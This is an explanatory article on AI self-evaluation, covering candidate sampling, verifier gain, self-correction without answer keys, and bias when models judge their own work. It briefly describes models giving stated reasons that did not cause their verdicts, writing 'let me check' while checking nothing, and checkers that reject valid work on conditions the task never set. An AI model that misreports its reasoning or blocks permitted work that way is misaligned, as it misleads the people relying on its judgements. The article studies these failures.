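# Can an AI system reject its own outputs and explain why?

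## What rejecting one's own work requires

In self-evaluation, a generative AI system judges its own output. A chatbot may draft five replies and pass one of them to the user. A coding assistant may write a patch, reread it, discard it and start again. Either system can also write a paragraph on what was wrong with the discarded drafts. Developers use self-evaluation to improve answers without paying people to check each one, and to pick out good examples for training later models. Whether the system rejects the right drafts is easily confused with whether the reason it writes down had anything to do with the rejection.

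### How one prompt yields several candidates

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) describe the standard mechanism in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

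If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), a prompt should yield the same answer on every run. To get different answers, the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw the less probable tokens. If a model gives a 70% probability to opening a solution with "multiply" and 20% to "add", about one run in five will open with "add". Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, the rest of the solution may then differ too. The outputs a system produces this way for one task are its candidates. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same from draw to draw, so five candidates are more like five attempts by one author than the work of five authors.

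A language model judges an output the same way it generates one, by continuing text. The software builds a new prompt from the task, the candidate output and an instruction to assess it, and the model responds with a verdict. The verdict may be accept or reject, a score from 1 to 10, or a preference between two candidates. One set of weights can therefore serve as both generator and evaluator. An evaluator in a fresh run receives the candidate as plain text, without any of the computation that produced it.

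### Arrangements for judging

In critique and revise, the model assesses its own draft in writing, then writes a new draft that answers the criticism. The new draft replaces the old one, with no choice between them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to do this, mostly with summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary places a story about a king named Steve in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary places the story in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a method called Self-Refine formalised this pattern, building on Constitutional AI, which had shown that models can evaluate outputs against written principles.

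*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes accept-or-resample from ranking. In accept-or-resample, the evaluator passes or fails a candidate, and the software draws another after a failure. In ranking, the evaluator picks the best of several candidates. Only accept-or-resample allows the evaluator to reject every candidate, because ranking always selects one, even when all of them are wrong.

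Best-of-N selection is the usual form of ranking. The software draws N candidates, the evaluator scores each, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. The score can be a written grade, the outcome of a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, or just the probability that the model assigns to the candidate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection with a language model as the evaluator improved on the base model by 9.5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, and by 18.5 and 21.3 points on the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT.

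Finally, developers can set up a separate evaluator that runs on the same model. It has its own instructions, perhaps an assigned persona, and may see only the finished candidate. This evaluator starts fresh but has the same training as the instance that produced the candidate. Some systems run several such instances and let them debate. Tayal and colleagues found in their survey that debate can improve reasoning even among identical models, but that instances with the same biases tend to reach a redundant consensus. They also found that current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies.

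### Telling, naming and deciding

Suppose a shop sells pens at £3 each and adds £5 for delivery, and a model must calculate the total price of twelve pens. One candidate answer is "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 42, so £42", but the correct total is £41.

To tell good work from bad, the system must reject this candidate and accept one that gives £41. To name the defect, it must identify the addition as the error. For the defect to be a reason for the decision, the faulty addition must have contributed to the rejection.

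A reason for rejecting an answer is faithful if it played a part in producing the verdict, whether or not it is true. Suppose an evaluator miscalculates 12 × 3 as 38 and rejects the candidate because of that. The verdict is right, and the reason is false but faithful. Suppose another evaluator rejects the candidate on the ground that 36 + 5 is 41. The verdict and reason are both correct, but perhaps this evaluator would reject any answer that short. A tester can check by correcting the sum to £41, changing nothing else, and asking again. If the evaluator still rejects the answer, the addition probably played no part in the original verdict, which would make the stated reason correct but unfaithful.

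Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the text of a reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, although the reason may match some computation inside the model that led to both. If the reason comes first, as part of a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), the verdict can depend on it but doesn't have to. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that verdicts that follow written reasoning are more stable than bare labels of "correct" or "incorrect". This finding is about the quality of the verdicts, and it could hold even if none of the written reasons reflected how the model reached its verdict.

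Saunders and colleagues studied the difference between telling that an answer is flawed and naming the flaw. They trained the same models to predict whether an answer contained any flaw, to write a critique, and to predict whether a given critique was valid. They found no clear trend of critiques catching up with the yes-or-no judgements as models grew, and inferred that even large models have relevant knowledge they do not articulate. Those models date from 2022, so the size of the gap may differ in current models, but the two abilities are distinct in any model. The study did not test a third ability, which is to state the flaw that actually led the model to reject the answer. A reader can check whether a critique is true by comparing it with the answer, but cannot tell from either text whether the critique affected the verdict.

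### The arithmetic of selection

How much accept-or-resample improves a system's output depends on the first ability alone. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, a the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct ones, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Every wrong candidate that passes is a false acceptance, and every correct one that fails is a false rejection. Among the candidates that pass, the share that is correct is

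pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

and this exceeds p only if a is greater than b. The expected number of draws before a candidate passes is 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b). With p = 0.4 and a = 0.9:

| Acceptance rate for wrong candidates (b) | Share of all candidates that pass | Correct share of those that pass | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 75% | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 72% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 40% | 1.1 |

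Out of a hundred candidates in the top row, 40 are correct and 60 are wrong. The evaluator passes 36 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so 36 of the 48 that pass are correct. In the bottom row, the evaluator still rejects one candidate in ten and could give a plausible reason each time, but the output is no better than it would be without an evaluator. So a system's sometimes rejecting its own work is not evidence that it can tell good from bad.

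*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the improvement over p the verifier gain, which is 35, 10 and 0 points in the three rows. The paper compares predicted and actual gains for 144 generator-evaluator pairs, and the two matched considerably more closely as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten.

In terms of odds, selection multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by a/b, the acceptance rate for correct candidates divided by the rate for wrong ones. False acceptances therefore do more damage than false rejections. An evaluator that passes only 30% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones raises the correct share from 40% to 80%, though it needs 6.7 draws on average to accept one. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a system can make up for false rejections by drawing again, but more draws don't lower the false-acceptance rate. If a strong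 model's single answers are right more often than a weak model's accepted ones, resampling can't make the weak model as accurate as the strong one. Their programming experiments used human-written unit tests as the evaluator. When they also penalized every wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

The formula is exact only for a single question or for questions of equal difficulty. If half the questions have p = 0.75 and half have p = 0.05, the average is still 0.4, and with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, 75% of the candidates accepted in one round over the whole set are correct, as before. But a system that has to answer every question must keep drawing candidates until it accepts one. It draws an average of 4.3 for each hard question and gets 19% of the hard questions right, compared with 93% of the easy ones, for an overall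 accuracy of 56%. When questions vary in difficulty like this, an answer accepted after many rejections is more likely to be wrong than one accepted early.

Best-of-N selection rarely fails because every candidate is wrong. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time, five independent candidates include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. But an evaluator that scores them at random still returns a correct answer only 40% of the time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models of that period were not reliably better than random at choosing among their own answers.

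When a system critiques and revises its own drafts, a false rejection overwrites good work. Suppose each round leaves a correct draft correct 90% of the time and repairs a wrong one 20% of the time. Over many rounds, the share of correct drafts settles at two thirds, so revision helps a generator that starts at 40% and hurts one that starts at 80%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the same kind of ceiling in real models and shows that accuracy can exceed it when an oracle, a checker that is never wrong, stops the loop as soon as an answer is right.

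### Why judging might be easier than producing

Everything so far depends on a being greater than b. The classic reason to expect this comes from the theory of computation. Finding the two factors of 8,633 takes a series of trial divisions, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply the argument to text. A system may have to search an enormous number of possible answers to find the most probable one. In the worst case this problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Computing the probability of an existing answer is easy, so a model can rate an answer highly but rarely generate it. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model toward the answers it rates highest. Their theory assumes that higher-rated answers are better, which has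 to be tested and varies with the task.

The generation-verification gap is the name for the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Song and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. Let an evaluator g assign a weight to each answer, for instance 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and let f[w] be the generator's output after this reweighting. Then

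gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

For pass-or-fail verdicts on one question, the gap is the gain computed above, 75 − 40 = 35 points. It is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with true quality across the generator's own answers. A generator that is right 99% of the time can improve by only one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement. Here the relative gap is 35/60, or 58%. They add that the method works only if the candidates differ in quality. Greedy decoding produces the same answer each time, so the evaluator has nothing to choose from.

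A task may be easy to check in principle while a given model lacks the skill to check it. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking a filled-in grid is far easier than completing one. Only the largest model gained from judging its own grids. It solved 9% of the puzzles unaided, and using its judgements to filter its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller models gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions, the gain from filtering stayed below one point at every size, including for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, since recognising a fact and recalling it seem to need the same knowledge.

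Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that last result. They distinguish factual gaps between recognising and producing an answer from computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. To study factual gaps, they trained open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictitious disease. Across model families, models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and in most cases the gap closed with more training. When asked about old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models could also often confirm thinly documented facts that they could not produce.

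The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Davidson and colleagues gave models a correct and a corrupted answer for each fact and asked for a verdict on each, while Song and colleagues had models sort their own candidates. A model that can recognise a correct answer still can't select one if none of its candidates is correct. The aesthetic kind of gap raises a separate problem, since a and b have no definite values without an independent standard of correctness, such as a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker.

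### Shared weights and blind spots

When an evaluator judges its own model's work, the relevant b is the rate at which it accepts the particular wrong answers that its weights tend to produce, which are not a fair sample of mistakes. Some of these are slips. The sum 36 + 5 = 42 may result from one unlucky draw, and a second reading has a good chance of catching it. Others are closer to misconceptions. Suppose training has left a model with a strong tendency to give Sydney as the capital of Australia. It will write Sydney in most of its candidates, accept Sydney as an evaluator, and reject Canberra when it comes up. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and p = 0.4, selection lowers the share of correct answers from 40% to 7%, while the system reports a high rate of agreement with itself. Zenil and colleagues make the general point that when one model family both proposes and judges answers, a good score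 may measure internal agreement rather than competence.

Lu and colleagues' results fit this argument. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions from other model families. Models also accepted each other's errors more often when their solutions were more similar. Testing for an own-error effect, in which authorship itself makes a model more lenient, requires experiments that hold the answer fixed and vary whose it is.

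Part of the pattern may also arise without favouritism, because recent reasoning models check their work as they produce it. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for two older families. If a model has already removed the errors it can catch, the ones left are those it misses, and b rises. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can write "let me check" and check nothing, but the reasoning still holds. An evaluator that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones (a = 0.9, b = 0.2) raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 75% among those it accepts. A second, fully independent check of the same quality would raise it to 93%, while one that repeated the first check's verdicts would leave it at 75%. A fresh run of the same weights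 falls somewhere in between, depending on how many of the errors are slips. A small gain from asking such a model to look again is therefore weak evidence that it cannot reject bad work, since it may have rejected much of it before giving its answer.

Models might also produce work that they cannot assess. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models learn to reproduce expert-like output directly, without relying on the understanding that people usually need to produce it. In the study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants each wrote answers and also picked the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the right one. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 picked correctly every time when the wrong options were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Models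 also answered questions about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story contained only one design.

These models date from 2023, and their scores should not be applied to current systems. The hypothesis is also narrower than its title suggests. It claims that people understand more than models that are equally good at producing. A model can fit that description and still accept its good answers more often than its bad ones, which is all that selection requires. The sensitivity to difficulty does carry over. Both a and b depend on how subtle the errors are, and a capable generator's errors tend to be subtle.

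### Added computation and missing information

A more general objection comes from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that anything computed from data alone cannot contain more information about a fact than the data does. A model computes its self-critique from its weights and the prompt, so the critique cannot contain more information than they do about the fact that settles whether a candidate is right. *ResidualAuth* (2026) applies this to language agents and proves that chain-of-thought text, reflection passes and any number of extra samples do not change the bound on what the agent can know about a hidden fact, provided they are computed from the same inputs plus random numbers.

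Huang and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it settles the matter. They argue that self-improvement extracts knowledge that is already in the model but hard to reach, so the gain is computational. For example, the number 8,633 fully determines its two prime factors, but someone still has to do the division to find them. Zenil and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of self-improvement, agree that the inequality sets a ceiling and that a procedure with limited resources may be working far below it.

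Huang and colleagues also drew up to 50 candidate answers per question and kept the one to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding without any outside information. The method involved no critique and no stated reasons, so a system can choose better among its own answers without naming a defect. When a system does give reasons, a better choice is therefore no evidence that those reasons influenced it.

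The objection and the reply concern different errors. A model can correct a wrong total for twelve pens on a second pass because the prompt contains everything needed to calculate it, but rereading the prompt won't reveal that the shop raised its prices yesterday. Tayal and colleagues similarly say that internal feedback cannot identify information the model lacks. Davidson and colleagues found a related problem when they trained their models on a changed fact. The models began giving the new answer, but as evaluators they still accepted the old one as well, since the new training text contained no statement that the old answer was false.

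Even when a model knows enough to judge its own answers, the benefit of filtering them runs out with repetition. Song and colleagues had models of several sizes filter their own answers to school mathematics problems, retrained them on the answers that passed, and repeated the cycle. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace for large and small models. In the model they examined for diversity, a large batch of answers became less likely to contain at least one correct answer, possibly because the evaluator had been discarding rare correct answers.

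To catch errors it can't find by rereading its own work, a system needs information from outside its weights, such as a search result, a compiler error or a failed test. Many working systems have such a source. A coding assistant that discards a patch after running the tests has used new information, so its record of good rejections is poor evidence of how well it would judge patches by rereading alone.

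## Tests of finding errors and choosing among one's own answers

To test whether a model can judge its own answers just by rereading them, testers need an answer key that the model cannot see. The model answers a question, then reviews its answer or ranks several answers, using only its weights and the prompt. The testers then grade the result against the key. In some early reports of self-correction, the correction procedure used the key, and the gains came from that.

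### Self-correction without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran two of those methods. Both are forms of critique and revise, with separate prompts for the answer, the feedback and the new answer. In the original experiments, software compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as one was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds this way, then removed the key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

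| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, key stops the loop | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the software uses the answer key, accuracy cannot fall, because the software keeps every right answer whatever the model writes in its feedback. The loop also reveals that an answer is wrong, since it continues only in that case. This hint helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a program with no ability to judge answers that started at 75.8% and replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would reach 87.9% after two rounds.

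Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there look relevant enough that asking the model to review its answer can push it towards another option. GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so its two-point loss on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions.

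Rewording the request for a review did not help. Across three different wordings, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, and Llama-2's fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

The study also found a flaw in the evidence for Self-Refine, the critique-and-revise method, on a constrained writing task. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did, so the second draft had better instructions as well as a critique. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

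### Why majority voting is the baseline

Two rounds of self-correction take five model calls, which could instead produce five separate answers. The simplest way to choose among several answers is to take the most common one, which requires no judgement. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to the GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. The debate reached 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote reached 88.2% with nine responses and 82.5% with only three.

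To show that judging its own candidate answers helps, a system has to do better than a vote among answers that uses the same amount of compute. Doing better than a single answer isn't enough, because several answers contain more information than one even if nobody evaluates them.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread over five values at 12% each. A vote over many candidate answers will almost always return the right one, even though most candidates are wrong. If 45% of the candidates instead agree on one wrong answer, the vote will almost always return that answer. An evaluator that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones would fix this. Out of a hundred candidates, it would accept 36 correct ones and nine with the popular wrong answer, so a vote among the accepted candidates would return the right answer.

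When a model generates many candidate answers, judging them works better than choosing the most common one mainly on questions where the most common answer is wrong. The model is also most likely to be making a systematic error on those questions, and an evaluator with the same weights may well make the same one.

Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two working fixes for the same bug, or two good essays on the same topic, will rarely be identical. For such tasks, researchers usually compare the system's choice with a candidate picked at random, which is a much weaker test.

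### Locating an error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues blamed the losses on poor judgement of correctness, but self-correction could also fail because a model finds the error and then fixes it badly. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle, including alphabetical sorting, arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first faulty step in four of the sets, with near-perfect agreement, and a program marked most of the fifth. Five models then had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none.

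GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%. PaLM 2, the only model examining its own work, reached 24.7% at best. The researchers also checked whether looking for a faulty step could separate right final answers from wrong ones. Most of the final answers were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 78 on their measure. PaLM 2 beat that score in only one of fifteen combinations of puzzle and prompting method, by less than a point.

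The models also became much worse at recognising a solution with no errors when they examined each step separately, especially when they wrote out reasoning about each one. The researchers attribute this to the extra checks, each of which adds another chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags a sound step 5% of the time, a sound solution with twelve steps has a 46% chance of rejection.

In the repair test, PaLM 2 received the location of the faulty step. It kept the earlier steps, regenerated the faulty one until the result differed, and completed the solution from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Regenerating from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%, so knowing the location of the error helped.

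PaLM 2 never received or wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the step. The experiment shows that sampling again at the location of the error often succeeds, which is a weaker result than the word "correct" in the paper's title suggests.

Some repairs also turned right answers wrong, since a solution can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. In one example, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" halfway through a sorting task but restored it in the final list, which was right. A critic could correctly point out the missing word and still be wrong to reject the final answer because of it. On the shuffled-objects puzzles, regenerating solutions from the known faulty steps would raise the accuracy of a model that started at 50% to 68.6%, but lower that of a model that started at 99% to 92.8%.

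### Picking one answer from several

Choosing among finished answers should be easier than finding a faulty step, because the model only has to pick the better one. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had each model generate several answers to a question, then pick the best from a numbered list. They compared these choices with random picks from the same lists. The tests covered school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the models included Phi-3-mini, the Llama 2 and 3 families, and GPT-4-Turbo.

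In 54 of 56 experiments, the models' choices were not significantly better than random ones. On trivia, Llama 2 7B scored 20.2%, much worse than the 37.1% from random choice. One of the two significant gains was also on trivia, where Llama 2 70B scored 56.4%, compared with 53.2% from random choice. Adding worked examples or chain-of-thought demonstrations to the prompt, or scoring each candidate separately, did not change the overall result.

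The models may have had some ability to choose, even though their results did not reach significance. Llama 3 70B did slightly better than random on all four tests, by about one point on each of the three scored in percentages. The averages also include questions where the candidates were all right or all wrong, so the choice could not affect the score. Still, these gains are small compared with the six points that GPT-3.5 gained from a vote among three answers.

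None of these early studies tested the reasoning models released since, which often check their work before answering. The 2026 studies used newer models but different designs, and none gave the three self-correction prompts to a current frontier reasoning model. The losses that Huang and colleagues measured therefore don't indicate how such a model would perform today.

Scoring methods have improved since then. An evaluator that grades in whole numbers often gives two candidates the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a method that averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the evaluator assigns to each. If the evaluator puts 60% on a grade of 4 and 40% on a grade of 5, the score is 4.4. The full method uses twenty grades, repeats the evaluation and averages over separate criteria.

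The researchers had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of computer work in a command-line environment. Single attempts succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. Choosing among the attempts using scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate to 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points out of a possible nine. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model from another company, so the result concerns selection in general, not a model rejecting its own work.

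One task in the study shows that a model can notice a defect without acting on it. Two attempts had each produced a faster version of a slow database query. The correct attempt had checked that the old and new versions gave the same output on the real database, while the failed one had built a new database and never made that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably noticed the omission but treated it as minor in its written reasoning, using phrases such as "slightly cleaner". With grades from 1 to 5, it scored the two attempts equally in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the correct one in the other 12. Averaged scores on the twenty-grade scale ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 trials and the failed one higher in 23. That is better than breaking each tie on the five-grade scale with a coin toss, which would give about 56 correct choices, but the model had never ranked the failed attempt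 higher on the five-grade scale.

### Accepting or rejecting a single answer

A system can use its judgment of an answer as a measure of confidence and withhold the answer if that confidence falls below a threshold. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each model chose an option on a multiple-choice question and was then asked whether its choice was correct. It answered "True" or "False" without giving a reason, and the relative probability of "True" was used as its confidence.

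The study's main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the self-check of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.886. The probability the model gave its answer when generating it, averaged per token, scored 0.555. When the model kept only the half of its answers with the highest self-check scores, 12.1% of them were wrong, compared with 36.2% when it kept the half with the highest original probabilities.

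Results were worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The Qwen model scored 0.667, and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.494. TinyLlama scored 0.363, meaning it usually gave higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. One would expect this if a model can detect its slips but not its misconceptions, though Phalod cautions that the two tests also differ in other ways.

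An alternative to the self-check is the total probability of the chosen option, without averaging by length, which needs no second prompt. For the Qwen model, it scored 0.742 on TruthfulQA, better than the self-check, and 0.753 on ARC-Challenge, where the self-check was better. The comparison is slightly uneven because choosing by total probability sometimes selects a different option. As with voting, a self-check is worth the extra computation only if it does better than what the first pass already provides.

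The usefulness of a model's verdict on a plain fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor check the most obscure facts, and they could do both for well-covered ones. They were better at checking than producing only for facts between these extremes. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at a low reasoning setting gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

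If those rates held for the model's own candidates, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, up from 50% before filtering. They may not hold, because the experimenters supplied the incorrect scores, whereas a model's own wrong answers are ones it already treats as plausible. The study provides some evidence that plausible errors are harder to reject. On questions about weekly music charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position in a neighbouring week than one picked at random from the top ten.

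A higher reasoning setting did not close the gap. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the OpenAI models became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, so they made fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, filter its own answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. To counter the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, the evaluation used separate questions to check whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. The researchers first measured how often the model accepted reference answers and subtly altered copies of them, then used these rates to predict how much filtering would help.

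The answers that passed the filter were more accurate than the unfiltered ones, so Gemini 2.5 Flash could reject its own work with some success. But the gain was smaller than predicted, so the model was apparently worse at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones than at telling reference answers from planted errors. On harder problems, it had to reject a larger share of its answers to maintain the gain.

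### Rejecting good work

A system that rejects many of its own answers may be discarding right ones. In the same study, the model also wrote new questions and answers to train a smaller model, and the filter discarded 2% of the items in a cybersecurity set but 61% in a law set. The model's accuracy on the law exam that the set imitated was 57%. If the answers it wrote for the set were right equally often, then 57 of every hundred were right and the filter kept only 39 items, so it discarded at least 18 right answers. Such losses matter little when a system can generate more material, but they matter more when it has to finish a particular task. In this study, the filtering did not harm the smaller model on any of the datasets.

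*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 19 models, including some of the most recent. Each model received a task, such as repairing a bug or handling a bank customer's request, and wrote a program to accept valid solutions and reject invalid ones. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen, covering 222 tasks. The solutions were not the models' own, so the results show how well models write checkers, not how lenient or harsh they are towards their own answers.

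| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% |

Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. This looks tolerable when a system is choosing among its own answers, because it could make up for false rejections by generating more candidates. If 40% of candidates are correct, at least 89% of those GPT-6 Astra accepts would be correct, based on its average rates.

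Drawing another candidate helps only if a valid one has some chance of passing, and in many cases it has none, which the averages don't show. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's checkers, about a third rejected every solution to their task, valid or not, and these checkers accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections. A system that kept drawing until such a checker passed something would discard every correct solution it drew until it ran out of time or money.

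Yin and colleagues traced some of the failures to conditions that the task had never set. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a query the instructions allowed. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions, calling the query an "unrelated or unsupported mutation". The message was false, since the query was allowed and changed nothing, but it faithfully reported the condition in the code that caused the rejection. This is easy to confirm in a written program, whereas a language model's verdict does not come with readable code.

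The models could test their checkers before submitting them. The researchers closely examined 16 faulty checkers, which they chose to explain failures and not as a representative sample. In eight cases, the model submitted the checker even though no valid solution had fully passed it in the model's own tests. In the other eight, valid solutions did pass, but the model had written those solutions itself and they happened to meet the unnecessary condition. One checker for a software repair accepted the model's own fix but would have rejected a legitimate fix in a different file. Testing it on more solutions of the same kind would not have exposed the fault, because the model had built the same assumption into the checker and the solutions.

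## Tests that vary whose work is being judged

A model that accepts its own wrong answer may be lenient toward its own work, or it may accept most wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Testers separate these explanations by changing the actual or apparent author. In one design, several models judge the same pool of wrong answers, and testers check whether each model accepts its own answers more often than the other models accept them. In another, testers present the same answer to the evaluator either as its own earlier work or as someone else's.

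### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing how often a model accepts its own errors and other models' errors is not enough to show that authorship affects its verdicts, because some models make errors that are harder to spot. Suppose any evaluator accepts 40% of model A's errors, which are subtle, and 10% of model B's, which are obvious. Authorship then has no effect on either model's verdicts, but A will look lenient towards itself because it accepts 40% of its own errors and 10% of B's. B will look unusually self-critical because it accepts 10% of its own errors and 40% of A's.

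A similar pattern appeared in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Each model then marked the steps in its own solutions and in those of the other two models.

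Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in either of the other two models' solutions. Gemini may therefore have missed its own errors because they were the hardest to find, rather than because it was lenient with itself. All three models found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, which had produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. Claude was therefore better at catching its own errors than the other models' errors, probably because its own were more obvious.

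Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the results on correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. If GPT-5's steps were just harder to follow, GPT-5 should have accepted fewer of them too, but it accepted a larger share of its own correct steps than of the other models'. This preference for their own correct steps reduces false rejections, so it does no harm by itself.

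On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But the bar is low, because an evaluator that approved every step would judge correctly the same share that the generator got right. In the test, 58% of steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 75% of all steps correctly but approved 56% of the wrong ones.

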